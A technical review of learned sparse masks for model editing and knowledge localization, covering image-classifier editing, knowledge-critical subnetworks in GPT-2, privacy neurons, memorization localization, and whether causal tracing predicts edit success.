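$$\min_\psi\; L(\theta + m\odot\delta_T) + \lambda\lVert m\rVert_0, \qquad m = g_\psi(x)$$

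The first term is the reliability loss, which is low when the edited classifier gives the desired output for $x$.

In a single inner step, a weight $j$ with loss slope $g_j$ moves by $-\eta m_j g_j$, which lowers the loss by about $\eta m_j g_j^2$. Opening the gate therefore lowers the loss by about $\eta g_j^2$ but adds a penalty of $\lambda$, so it improves the objective only when $\eta g_j^2$ exceeds $\lambda$. With $\eta = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 0.001$, a weight with a slope of 3 is selected because it lowers the loss by about 0.009. A slope of 0.5 lowers the loss by only about 0.00025, which is less than the penalty.

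So to first order, the objective selects the weights with the steepest slopes on the edit input. It contains no control inputs, so it doesn't measure how those weights affect other inputs. The paper calls the L0 term an indirect, data-free way to encourage locality. In the bound $c\,\eta/G$ from the first-order argument, where $\eta$ is the steepest slope on the other input, the outer loop increases $G$ without accounting for $\eta$.

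With more inner steps, the outer loss reflects how the gradients change as the weights move. Five steps gave slightly better edits than one, and ten gave no further improvement.

### Practice errors made by pasting

The hypernetwork needs many practice errors, and real ones are slow to collect. The researchers made artificial ones with CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image onto another. The patches covered about 5% to 33% of the image. A pasted patch usually shifts the classifier's output probabilities, and the practice edit has to restore those the classifier gave for the clean image. This requires no labels, because the target is the classifier's own output.

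Unlike a practice edit, which restores an output the classifier could already produce for the clean image, a real edit may have to teach the classifier something new. The researchers also tried adversarial perturbations, which are small pixel changes calculated to alter the prediction. These gave similar results but took more computing time.

Backpropagating from the outer loss through the whole inner loop into the hypernetwork is computationally demanding, so the researchers first fitted a mask directly for each practice error, in ten optimisation steps from a random start. They then trained the hypernetwork to reproduce the fitted mask from the image's features. This took about nine hours on one graphics card.

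The hypernetwork receives the image's features but not the correct label, so it selects the same weights for a given image whichever label the edit is meant to produce. KnowledgeEditor, by contrast, takes both the old and the new answer as input.

### From 86 million weights to 18,432 gates

A search over every weight in the classifier would be too large, so the researchers narrowed it in two steps. They first fine-tuned ten groups of three consecutive layers, from layers 1–3 to layers 10–12, on 100 images of volleyballs the classifier had mislabelled as basketballs. They tried the feed-forward parts (MLPs) and the attention parts separately. Changing attention harmed locality, and the feed-forward parts of layers 8 to 10 gave the best balance between generalisation and locality. Volleyballs mislabelled as basketballs are also one of the test groups in their benchmark, so the choice of layers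 was not fully independent of the test. It should not favour the learned masks over random ones, however, since both use the same layers.

They then placed one gate on each intermediate unit in each of the six selected matrices. ViT-B/16 has 3,072 such units per layer, so there are 18,432 gates, each covering 768 weights. Together they cover about 14 million weights, or 16.5% of the classifier.

The objective contains an L0 norm, but the code penalises the sum of the gates' values, which is an L1 term. Each gate is a steep sigmoid, $\text{sigmoid}(10\,m_j)$. Training can normally lower an L1 penalty on soft gates without changing the edit, by shrinking a gate and enlarging the parameter change it multiplies. That is harder here because the inner loop takes only five steps at a fixed learning rate.

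At test time, a threshold $\rho$ turns the gates into zeros and ones. The editor then fine-tunes the selected weights on the correct label until the loss falls below 0.01, for at most 100 steps. Raising $\rho$ makes the mask sparser without retraining the hypernetwork. The paper reports that the value of $\lambda$ hardly affected the results. The hypernetwork therefore mainly ranks the units for each image, and the user sets the density with the threshold.

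### The benchmark

To find natural images that the classifier gets wrong, the researchers compared it with a stronger version of the same architecture on a large collection of Flickr photos. They kept the images for which the two models' labels were furthest apart in WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings. They took the stronger model's labels as candidates for the correct ones, and two of the researchers checked them. This produced 2,354 images in 16 groups, each containing one kind of mislabelling. The largest group has 410 images of jeeps labelled as half-tracks, and the smallest has 49 of umbrellas labelled as restaurants.

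Two further sets contain generated images: 860 oil paintings of 22 kinds of object, and 1,092 objects of 32 kinds under stage lighting.

Each edit uses one image, and the generalisation score is the edited classifier's accuracy on the other images in the same group. This is a broader test than checking an edit on paraphrases of a question. In the natural groups, the other images show different objects of the same kind. In the generated sets, they can show a different kind of object, so an edit on a painted stingray counts as general if it also corrects the prediction for a painted syringe.

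To test locality, the researchers collected 2,071 control images from the validation sets of ImageNet and two variants with drawings and other renderings. They chose images on which the classifier was close to undecided. Ordinary ImageNet photos would make the test too easy, because most lie far from any decision boundary and keep their labels even after a damaging edit.

These control images are hard in general, but the researchers did not match them to each edit. With only about two control images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, an edit that made the model classify every real basketball as a volleyball would probably barely lower the locality score. CounterFact includes control prompts about neighbouring subjects to catch that kind of damage.

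### Generalisation against locality

Nearly every method corrected the edited image itself, so the comparison depends on the other two scores. The researchers thresholded the masks at five densities:

| Share of the three feed-forward layers | Share of the whole classifier |
|---|---|
| 75% | 12.4% |
| 50% | 8.25% |
| 25% | 4.13% |
| 10% | 1.65% |
| 5% | 0.83% |

As the density fell, locality rose and generalisation fell. The learned masks gave the best trade-off of the methods tested, on both natural and generated images. The same held for ViT-S/16, a smaller classifier. The paper reports these results as curves, without a table of scores, so the exact size of the lead is hard to state.

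Versions of KnowledgeEditor and MEND trained for the image classifier had low locality on the natural images and generalised poorly on the generated ones. LoRA preserved other predictions well but also generalised poorly. KN and SPT, which select weights by gradient-based scores, had a worse trade-off between generalisation and locality than the hypernetwork. This suggests that the hypernetwork had learned something more useful than the size of the gradient on a single image.

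When several images of the same confusion were available, averaging their gate values before applying the threshold improved the edits further. Three images worked better than two, and two better than one.

### The random-mask control

The researchers replaced the learned masks with random masks of the same density to test whether sparsity alone could produce a good trade-off. They also tested fine-tuning with an L1 or L2 penalty on the change.

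Random masks did about as well as fine-tuning with the L1 penalty, which generally beat the L2 penalty. Random masks fell clearly behind the learned masks only when fewer than 1.65% of the classifier's weights could change. Only one of the five densities is below that point: 0.83%, where the mask selects about 920 of the 18,432 gates, or roughly 700,000 weights.

Above that density, then, much of the benefit came from changing fewer weights, regardless of which ones. This makes sense for the denser masks, because a mask that selects 75% of the units overlaps heavily with any other mask of that density, so a good choice can differ little from a random one. At 5%, two random masks share only about one in twenty of their selected units, so the choice can matter much more.

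It is less obvious why a random mask should help. By the first-order argument, it should do about as well as no mask if both edits change the output on the edited image by the same amount, but they may not. The researchers fine-tuned with RMSProp, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step so that weights with small gradients move about as far as weights with large ones. With 14 million weights moving at once, a single step could change the output far more than is needed to correct the label. When De Cao and colleagues fine-tuned language models with RMSProp, they similarly found that the updates were almost uniform across the model and that one step was usually enough to change the answer. With a random mask, each step changes the output less, so fine-tuning can stop closer to the minimum change needed.

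If this explanation is right, a smaller learning rate would provide some of the same benefit without a mask. Cai and Cao's result with MEMIT is consistent with this, since setting random entries of the update to zero worked no better than shrinking the whole update. Random masks did better than the L2 penalty, which suggests that they do more than keep the change small, but the researchers did not match the sizes of the changes, so the comparison is inconclusive.

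### How specific the masks are

The hypernetwork might also have learned one good mask and used it for every image. To check, the researchers measured the overlap between masks at the sparsest setting, the way Iurada and colleagues did for TaLoS. Masks overlapped substantially for images in the same group and much less for images in different groups. Two random masks at this density would overlap by about 0.026.

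The masks therefore depend on the image, but the same result is weaker evidence that each mask contains the weights responsible for a particular error. The hypernetwork computes its mask from the image's features, and two photos of volleyballs have similar features, so their masks would probably be similar even if the selected units had no particular connection to volleyballs. A better test would correct a volleyball error using the mask predicted for a jeep, or one mask averaged over all groups. If those edits were just as good, predicting a mask for each error would have no advantage over a well-chosen fixed mask.

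### Language models

All of this evidence comes from image classifiers, and each test applied a single edit to a fresh copy of the model. As of late 2026, no published language-model editor appears to predict an L0-penalised mask over single weights or MLP units for each new fact. The closest methods choose whole weight matrices or layers.

*HiEdit* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adds a selecting network to an editor that works much like MEND. For each fact, the network uses the gradients of 12 MLP matrices in Llama-3-8B to score them, then selects the best six. This number is fixed in advance, so there is no L0 penalty. A straight-through gradient trains the selection, and the reward compares the edit on the selected matrices with the same edit on all 12. Six matrices hold about 4.4% of the model's weights, and the update can change every weight in them.

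Wang and colleagues also ran a random control. These are the scores after 8,000 edits from zsRE, applied one after another with the MEND-style editor:

| Matrices changed by each edit | Efficacy | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 80.06 | 27.00 |
| Random six, during editing only | 81.00 | 30.32 |
| Random six, during training and editing | 80.12 | 33.60 |
| Six with the largest gradients | 74.56 | 23.32 |
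| Six chosen by the network | 83.58 | 41.75 |

(The paper's own comparison with random selection lists 48.42 for the learned choice, but its ablation gives that figure for a different type of editor.)

As with the image classifier, random selection provided part of the benefit, but here the learned choice added much more, at least 8 points of specificity. Selecting the matrices with the largest gradients was worse than selecting at random, much as Ilin and colleagues found for single weights. Specificity in this test is accuracy on unrelated questions, so it isn't a pure measure of locality. The unedited model scored only 38.64, so the edits with the learned choice must have improved some unrelated answers.

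The advantage nearly disappeared on CounterFact. With the same type of editor, specificity was 45.70 for the learned choice and 44.79 when every edit changed all the matrices.

The random control also does not show whether the choice has to differ from fact to fact. The network selected some layers almost every time, including layer 13 for more than 88% of the 2,000 facts that Wang and colleagues examined. It selected layers 20 and 24 more often for facts about music, and layers 14 and 15 more often for facts about causes of death, but this comparison covered only 32 facts. A fixed set of the six most frequently chosen matrices might do nearly as well.

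For editors that change one layer, using the same layer for every fact comes close to choosing the best layer for each. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) used a variant of ROME to edit each fact at every layer of three language models. They compared each fact's own best layer with the single layer that worked best on average. On CounterFact, accuracy on the edited prompt in GPT-2 XL was 1.000 for the individual layers and 0.987 for the fixed one, and the two were equal in Gemma3-12B. The largest gaps were on WikiBio, a set of biographical texts, where the individual layers scored 0.930 in Gemma3-12B and the fixed layer 0.854. These scores measure only whether the edit worked, so two layers with the same score could still differ in how much editing them disturbs other facts.

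Other recent editors choose layers for each edit by a rule instead of a trained network. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) selects the layer that responds most strongly to the new fact, after correcting for the size of its weights, and edits that layer and its two neighbours. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Gu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) edits models that answer questions about images. It measures how much each MLP raises the probability of the desired answer and edits the layers with the largest increase, which is meant to help the edits carry over to related questions. For locality, it relies on a separate classifier that sends unrelated questions through the original weights.

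## Masking weights to find those a fact depends on

Most of the masks described so far select weights to change. A mask can also delete the weights it selects, which shows what the model loses without them. If deleting a few weights removed one fact and nothing else, those weights would be an obvious place to edit that fact. Learned masks come fairly close to such selective removal in several language models. But very different masks can suppress the same facts, so a learned mask does not show where the model stores them.

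### Neurons that set the number of a verb

De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021) did an early search of this kind in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, but for neurons instead of weights. They studied an LSTM, an older kind of language model that reads text one word at a time and updates a vector of hidden values at each word. They wanted to find the few of its 1,300 hidden values, or units, that determine whether the next verb is singular or plural.

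After "The doctors definitely", for example, the model should prefer "admire" to "admires". The method replaces the hidden vector $h$ at the word "doctors" with

$$\hat h = (1-m)\odot h + m\odot b$$

where the mask $m$ selects units and $b$ holds new values for them. Training adjusts both until the model prefers the other verb form. It uses hard concrete gates with a limit on the expected number of selected units, and a KL term discourages changes to the model's other predictions. Testing every combination would take far too long, since there are about 118 billion ways to choose just four units from 1,300.

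Changing five units at the subject flipped the verb in 88.8% of the test sentences. On a second task, where the model continues "The economist ate because" with "he" or "she", changing an average of 5.7 units flipped the pronoun in 95.8% of cases. In ten runs of the search on verbs, the same four units appeared every time, and only the fifth varied. Training with REINFORCE instead of hard concrete gates took seven times as long and selected more units, with lower accuracy.

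De Cao and colleagues conclude that these units play no other discernible role. But their test sentences came from templates with small pools of words, such as 20 nouns and 15 verbs, so they could easily have missed other roles. Overwriting a unit with a chosen value also shows only that the unit can control the verb. To find out whether the model normally depends on a component, researchers have to remove it.

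### Knowledge-critical subnetworks

In *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023) masked individual weights in GPT-2, at four sizes from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They took groups of 11 to 19 related facts from WordNet, such as "A message is a type of communication", and three larger groups from ConceptNet, a database of common-sense facts. They call a subnetwork knowledge-critical if removing it makes the model lose the target facts but otherwise behave as before.

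The mask $m$ marks the subnetwork, so the model that remains has the weights $(1-m)\odot\theta$. Training minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

- Suppression: the KL divergence between a uniform distribution over the vocabulary and the remaining model's prediction for the last word of a target fact. It is lowest when the model gives every word the same probability.
- Maintenance of other facts: the KL divergence between the original and remaining models' predictions on control facts, 9,751 of them for WordNet.
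- Maintenance of language: the same divergence on ordinary Wikipedia text.
- Density: the average of $\text{sigmoid}(l_i)$, where $l_i$ is the trainable number behind gate $i$.

Each gate opens with probability $\text{sigmoid}(l_i)$, so the density loss is the expected density, an L0 penalty like the one Louizos and colleagues use. The gates are binary in the forward pass and are trained with a straight-through gradient.

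The search covers only the weight matrices in the upper half of the layers, about 42 million weights in GPT-2 small. The table shows how deletion changed perplexity, averaged over the seven WordNet groups and three random seeds. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability the model gives the right word, so higher is worse.

| Deleted from GPT-2 small | Density | Target facts | Control facts | Ordinary text |
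|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original perplexity) | 0% | 162.4 | 73.2 | 37.7 |
| Weights in the learned mask | 1.4% | +590.9 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Random weights | 1.4% | +24.3 | +14.6 | +2.2 |
| Neurons in the learned mask | 4.7% | +715.9 | +22.2 | +4.1 |
| Random neurons | 4.7% | +23.8 | +8.3 | +8.3 |

The random-mask control is convincing evidence that the choice of weights matters a great deal. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen weights affected the target facts far less and everything else more.

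The size of the effect is harder to judge. A perplexity of 162 means that the model typically gave the right word a probability of 1 in 162, so its recall of these facts was already poor. After the deletion, the right word was on average about a third as likely as before. Facts about magnitudes accounted for more than half of the average perplexity rise of 591. Their perplexity rose by 2,217, compared with 62 for facts about buildings. The masks are also less sparse than 1.4% suggests, since that is about 600,000 weights for an average of 14 facts. Bayazit and colleagues chose among saved versions of each mask using limits on these same measures, which partly explains the small changes on the controls.

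The method also worked on larger versions of GPT-2. For three groups of facts, target perplexity rose by an average of 256 in GPT-2 medium, 5,780 in GPT-2 large and 536 in GPT-2 XL, while control perplexity rose by about 3. In GPT-2 XL, random masks raised control perplexity by only 0.1, so the learned masks harmed control facts more than random ones did, unlike in the smaller models.

### Control facts matter more than sparsity

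Bayazit and colleagues then left out one loss at a time, using three groups of facts and two seeds:

| Loss left out | Density | Target facts | Control facts | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4% | +378 | +1.6 | +0.5 |
| Suppression | 0.5% | −7 | −3.2 | +0.2 |
| Maintenance of other facts | 0.2% | +21,141 | +1,697.5 | +0.2 |
| Maintenance of language | 0.8% | +260 | +9.0 | +25.9 |

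Training without the control facts produced a mask that was seven times sparser but did about a thousand times as much damage to other facts. The mask contained weights that GPT-2 needs for any sentence of this form. An L0 penalty alone would favour this mask over the one that preserves the control facts.

Masking even fewer units can do more harm. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) found that masking three neurons was enough to make a 72-billion-parameter model collapse completely.

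Masks over whole neurons had worse side effects than masks over single weights. They suppressed the target facts slightly more, but raised control perplexity by 22.2, compared with 8.3 for random neurons. Bayazit and colleagues suspect that each neuron takes part in too many behaviours for a mask to separate them. The neuron masks also deleted more than three times as much of the network, so comparing them with the weight masks does not isolate the effect of grouping weights by neuron.

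Suppression carried over only weakly to new wordings. On 20 paraphrase templates not used in training, perplexity on three groups of target facts rose by 492 to 916, or roughly 15% to 28% of GPT-2 small's initial average of 3,231. On the wording used in training, perplexity for the same groups at least doubled.

### Fine-tuning after the deletion

If the deleted weights are critical for a fact, a model without them should also struggle on a task that needs it. Bayazit and colleagues tested this on CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of questions with five possible answers. They identified the ConceptNet facts behind 363 test questions, trained a mask to suppress those facts in GPT-2 small, deleted the selected weights and fine-tuned the rest of the model on the benchmark. The table shows accuracy on the 363 questions, and how it changed when weights had been missing from the start:

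| Part that fine-tuning trains | Intact model | Random weights deleted | Learned mask deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| New answer layer only | 37.2% | −3.2 | −14.4 |
| LoRA | 48.7% | −1.8 | −4.0 |
| All weights | 42.8% | +2.4 | −3.6 |

When only a new answer layer was trained, the model did barely better than guessing. With LoRA, the gap between the learned and random masks shrank to 2.2 points, or about eight questions. Training all the weights allowed the deleted ones to take new values. Accuracy over the whole test set of 1,221 questions then fell by 5.1 points, more than it did on the targeted questions, so the loss was not specific to the suppressed facts.

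Bayazit and colleagues found better evidence of specificity in a further test. They trained a mask on the facts behind half of the 363 questions, and accuracy was on average 3.6 points lower on that half than on the other.

### The same facts, different weights

Bayazit and colleagues trained masks for the same facts from three random seeds. Of all the weights in at least one mask, only about 3.7% were in all three. Masks for three different groups of facts, all trained from one seed, overlapped by about 3.6%. Searching again for the same facts therefore gave about as much overlap as searching for different facts, although the shared seed may have raised the second figure.

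The masks did agree on the general area. They were densest in the first and last of the masked layers, and in the same few attention heads. But deleting the weights they had in common had almost no effect:

| Deleted from GPT-2 small | Density | Target facts | Control facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mask (average) | 1.2% | +379 | +0.7 |
| Weights in all three masks | 0.1% | +8 | +3.7 |
| Weights in at least two masks | 0.5% | +5 | +4.5 |
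| Weights in any of the masks | 3.1% | +1,984 | +44.9 |

Deleting the union of the masks raised target perplexity about five times as much as deleting one mask, so each mask had left behind weights that still supported the facts. This doesn't fit the idea that the shared weights stored the facts and the rest were noise, since deleting the shared weights should then have done most of the damage. Deleting the union also did more harm to control facts than deleting one mask did, about as much as deleting a random mask of the same size.

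A toy example produces the same pattern. Suppose 100 weights each add 0.1 to the score of the right answer, for a total of 10, and the best wrong answer scores 7. Deleting any 31 of the weights lowers the right answer to 6.9, so an enormous number of masks work, all with the same L0 penalty. Two such masks, picked at random, share about 10 weights. Deleting only those 10 leaves a score of 9, so the model still answers correctly. Deleting all 52 weights that appear in either mask leaves 4.8. Each mask suppresses the answer, even though the model stores it across all 100 weights.

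Coarser masks were more repeatable. Neuron masks from different seeds overlapped by 34% to 44%, partly because they were denser, and deleting the neurons common to all three masks still raised target perplexity by 64. The units that De Cao and colleagues found in their LSTM recurred even more reliably, but their search had only 1,300 candidates.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, deliberately looked for different sets of connections in GPT-2 that could do the same task, which was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. They trained masks over the connections between the model's attention heads and MLPs, and penalised each new mask for reusing connections from an earlier one. Two of the masks kept 1,158 and 1,289 connections, under 4% of the total, and had only 96 in common. With every other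 connection set to zero, either set chose the right name every time. Yet deleting either set from the full model lowered accuracy to about 46%, even though most of the other set was still in place. A set of connections can therefore be sufficient for a task, and deleting it can break the task, even if it isn't the only mechanism for that task.

Masks that select weights for training aren't unique either. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) drew 20 random masks, each covering 1% of a small language model's weights, and fine-tuned the selected weights with reinforcement learning. Nearly all of these runs matched or beat fine-tuning every weight, although any two masks shared almost no weights.

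### Masks tested on a known storage site

Nobody knows where a model stores what it learned in pre-training, so a mask usually can't be checked against a known location. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, got around this by training new text into weights they had selected, as *LACUNA* (2026) later did with personal data. They took 156 sentences about things that became widely known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. For each sentence, they picked 1% of the model's MLP neurons at random and fine-tuned only their output weights until the model had memorised the sentence.

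Several methods then had to find the planted neurons. One trained hard concrete gates so that the model could reproduce the sentence with as few open neurons as possible. Another used soft gates with an L1 penalty. Integrated gradients, a method without a mask, scores each neuron by adding up gradients as its activation rises from zero to its normal value. The table shows the percentage of planted neurons that each method found when it could select 1% of the neurons in each layer:

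| Method | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard concrete gates | 49.5 | 29.7 | 34.3 | 36.8 |
| Soft gates with L1 penalty | 48.1 | 19.3 | 37.0 | 39.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 20.5 | 4.3 | 11.6 | 12.8 |
| Random choice | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Both kinds of mask did far better than chance, but at least half of the neurons they selected were wrong. The L0 penalty had a clearer advantage over L1 when the methods could select 5% of the neurons. At that limit, hard concrete gates found 76.4% of the planted neurons in Pythia-6.9B, compared with 66.5% for soft gates.

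Chang and colleagues point out that some of the planted neurons may not have contributed to the memorised sentence, in which case no method could be expected to find them. But the test guarantees that the new information is confined to a small set of neurons, which may not be true of anything the model learned in pre-training.

Their other test used passages that the models had memorised in pre-training, such as famous quotations, addresses and software licences. They deleted the highest-ranked 0.5% of neurons in every layer except the bottom one and measured how many words of each passage the model still predicted correctly. On Pythia-6.9B, deleting the neurons ranked highest by hard concrete gates lowered accuracy by 57.7 percentage points on the target passage, but also by 14.7 points on other memorised passages. With integrated gradients, the drops were 32.3 and 4.9 points. Deleting random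 neurons had almost no effect on either.

Part of this side effect was to be expected because the masks were trained without control inputs. Bayazit and colleagues' masks also damaged other facts when trained without control facts. But the damage tended to fall on related passages. Deleting the neurons for one mailing address also harmed the model's memory of other addresses, and the same happened among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Chang and colleagues could not tell whether the masks are imprecise or the model uses the same neurons for related passages.

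Later work suggests that the type of text matters. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, trained small models on children's stories, with either 100 ordinary stories or 100 stories followed by random tokens repeated 128 times. Both pruning and integrated gradients did more damage to the model's general ability when the memorised text was an ordinary story. Success at deleting strange sequences may therefore be weak evidence that these methods work on ordinary facts. In *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026), which proposes a rival method, hard concrete pruning reduced memorisation in small models but substantially lowered their accuracy. The pruning failed completely when a trigger in the prompt set off the memorised text.

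### Privacy neurons

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Learnable Privacy Neurons Localization in Language Models*, used hard concrete masks to stop a model from revealing personal information. They worked with GPT-Neo models of 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters, on emails from Enron and cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Training alternates between making the private words less likely and preserving the model's predictions on the text as a whole. An L0 penalty limits the number of deleted neurons.

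On the court cases, the larger model's accuracy at reproducing private words fell from 63.3% to 20.0%, while its accuracy on other text fell from 80.0% to 74.7%. The smaller model's accuracy fell from 31.9% to 18.1% on private words and from 59.1% to 50.2% on other text. These losses of 5 to 9 points on other text are not negligible, although the paper describes performance as unaffected. The mask had to delete about 3.5% of the neurons to remove nearly all of the memorised private words, and accuracy on other text started to fall once it deleted more than 2%.

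The selected neurons were in every layer, with a higher share in the MLPs than in attention. Masks trained on two separate sets of dates overlapped heavily, while masks for different categories, such as people and dates, overlapped less. This suggests that the masks found neurons for a type of word more than for particular secrets. In one example, the edited model wrote "the" where a name belonged. It may have become worse at producing names in general, and the experiments don't rule this out because they didn't test names that weren't private. They also didn't include a random mask for comparison.

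### Larger models and other question formats

In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) came closest to replicating Bayazit and colleagues' work on larger models. They adapted the method to OLMo-2 and Gemma-2 models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, and trained masks over attention heads and MLP neurons instead of single weights. Each mask targets one fact in one question format. For example, the fact that Paris is the capital of France gets one mask for open questions, another for filling in a blank, and others for multiple choice and for judging whether a statement is true.

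The training loss measures whether the selected components are sufficient to recover the fact, as well as the effect of deleting them. To test sufficiency, the researchers replace "France" in the question with placeholder letters, so that the model can't answer, and then copy in the selected components' activations from a normal run. If the components carry the fact, the model should answer correctly again. Other terms in the loss protect the same fact in other formats and other facts in the same format, and an L1 penalty on the binary mask limits its density.

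For facts about official languages in OLMo-2-7B, deleting the selected components lowered accuracy on the target by 29% to 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on the protected questions fell by at most 8%. In Gemma-2-27B, the drop on the target ranged from 10% to 93%, so some masks had little effect. These results are better than those from Bayazit and colleagues' neuron masks, but the two studies measured different things, and accuracy can stay the same while probabilities shift. Elhelo and colleagues also did not train their masks to preserve ordinary text.

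Masks for the same fact in different formats hardly overlapped, even when training did not push them to differ. Elhelo and colleagues conclude that language models store a fact at least partly separately for each format. The results from different seeds are a reason for caution, because if many sets of components can suppress a fact, training that protects the other formats may find a separate set for each format even if the formats share many components.

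Evidence that does not depend on masks also supports their conclusion. They followed OLMo-3-7B through 105 stages of its training and checked when it learned each fact in each format. In 47.9% of the cases they could test, the model could already retrieve the fact in one format and could handle a second format in general, but still failed on that fact in the second format.

Suppressed facts were also partly recoverable. In Gemma-2-9B, deleting the components for a landmark's country lowered accuracy by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12% to 30% when it reasoned step by step first. An edit that targets a fact in one format could likewise leave the old answer recoverable in another.

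Elhelo and colleagues did not determine how many different sets of components can support one fact in a single format. They suggest repeating the search for the same fact and format, each time excluding the components that earlier masks selected.

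## Whether the located weights are the best ones to edit

Locating a fact in order to edit it assumes that the weights the model uses to express the fact are also the ones an editor can most easily change to alter it, and the ones that can be changed with the least harm to other facts.

### How the answers can differ

Suppose a model's scores for two facts depend on the same three weights. An editor has to lower the first score by 2 and can change only one weight.

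| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current value | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Slope of the fact's score | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Slope of the other fact's score | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Fall in the fact's score if the weight is deleted | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Change needed to lower the fact's score by 2 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Resulting shift in the other fact's score | −2 | −2 | 0 |

A search by deletion would select weight 1. Weight 2 is already zero, so deleting it has no effect, but it is the easiest to edit because it has to move only half as far as the others. Only weight 3 can be edited without changing the other fact.

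To first order, deleting weight $j$ lowers the fact's score by the weight's current value, $\theta_j$, times the slope of the score with respect to that weight. How easily the fact can be edited and how much the edit harms the other fact depend only on slopes, as in the first-order argument for sparse edits, so there is no general reason to expect a deletion mask to select the best weights to edit.

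### Causal tracing and edit success

Hase and colleagues tested whether edits work best in the layers that a model uses to recall a fact. They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly, and located each one with causal tracing, the method behind the choice of layers for ROME and MEMIT. It has three steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and save its internal vectors.
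2. Add random noise to the input vectors of the subject and run the model again. In this example, the probability of "Seattle" falls from 0.923 to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but copy in the saved MLP outputs of a few neighbouring layers (five in most of these tests) at one token. The share of the lost probability that comes back is the tracing effect.

They then used ROME to edit each fact at nine layers, one at a time, and measured how much each edit raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. At most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

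ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for the tracing effect to explain. Fine-tuning a single layer, with a cap on how much each weight could change, is a more demanding test. With that method, the choice of layer explained 75.6% of the variation in score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 75.8%.

The result also held when Hase and colleagues located facts by setting MLP outputs to zero, which is closer to what a deletion mask does. It held for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, and for erasing facts, where location might seem to matter most. Tracing helped most in an artificial task that imitates the tracing procedure, in which the editor had to make the model give the right answer despite the noise, but even there it explained at most 3.2% more of the variation.

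Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute, because all layers add to the same vector. A fact could then be stored in many layers, and editing the layers the model uses would have no special advantage.

For ROME's usual edits, the layer and the tracing effect together explained only 1.5% of the variation in how well the edits preserved neighbouring facts, so tracing didn't help identify the least harmful layer either. But all of these tests compared whole layers. A mask can select from tens of millions of weights within one layer, and the choice of weights may matter more than the choice of layer.

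### Edits inside and outside a learned mask

In *Understanding Language Model Circuits through Knowledge Editing*, Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024) trained hard concrete masks over single weights in GPT-2 so that the selected subnetwork could judge statements such as "A cat is a kind of animal" true or false, as the full model did. They then switched the subnetwork back to generating text and fine-tuned it on 198 false statements, such as "A British Shorthair is a kind of dog". For comparison, they fine-tuned the complement, meaning all the weights outside the mask.

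The paper reports the median loss on the new answers, which the table converts into probabilities:

| Density of the mask | New answer after editing the subnetwork | New answer after editing the complement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.04% | 98.7% |
| 35% | 0.03% | 90.5% |
| 25% | 0.03% | 90.5% |
| 15% | 0.009% | 90.6% |
| 5% | 0.009% | 90.7% |

The learned subnetwork was harder to edit than its complement, though it gave the true answers a higher probability before editing. Size does not explain the gap, because at a density of 50% both parts have the same number of weights. A random half of the weights also did about as well as its own complement.

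However, Ge and colleagues kept every weight outside the part they were editing at zero. The complement was a badly damaged model, and it may have been easy to edit because little of the old answers remained to override. When someone edits part of an intact model, the rest of the network still produces the old answer. Editing was most successful in the full model, which suggests that the two parts work together.

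A mask trained on a grammar task produced the same pattern, so the resistance wasn't specific to weights that express the edited facts. The experiment also measured only whether the edit produced the new answer, not whether it preserved other facts.

### The best edit at a random place

Even a fair comparison between located and random places can mislead if the edits are poor. Wang and Veitch (2025) showed this in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* with edits that make Alpaca-7B answer more truthfully. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions.

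An earlier method trains a small classifier on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads to tell true answers from false ones. It picks the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers, then shifts their outputs in the direction that separates the two. Wang and Veitch compared these heads with 16 random sets of 16 heads, and the located heads were clearly better. Editing many of the random sets had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

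But the method uses the same internal vectors to choose the heads and to compute the shift, so a head whose outputs barely separate true answers from false ones also gets a noisy shift. To avoid this, Wang and Veitch trained the edit at each location by gradient descent, using pairs of true and false answers.

With trained edits, editing the located heads worked about as well as editing all the heads, but editing random sets of 16 heads often worked just as well. The first result therefore isn't strong evidence that truthfulness depends on the located heads. Wang and Veitch then edited 24 random heads one at a time, and five of these single-head edits matched the edit to all the heads. None of the five heads had an especially accurate classifier.

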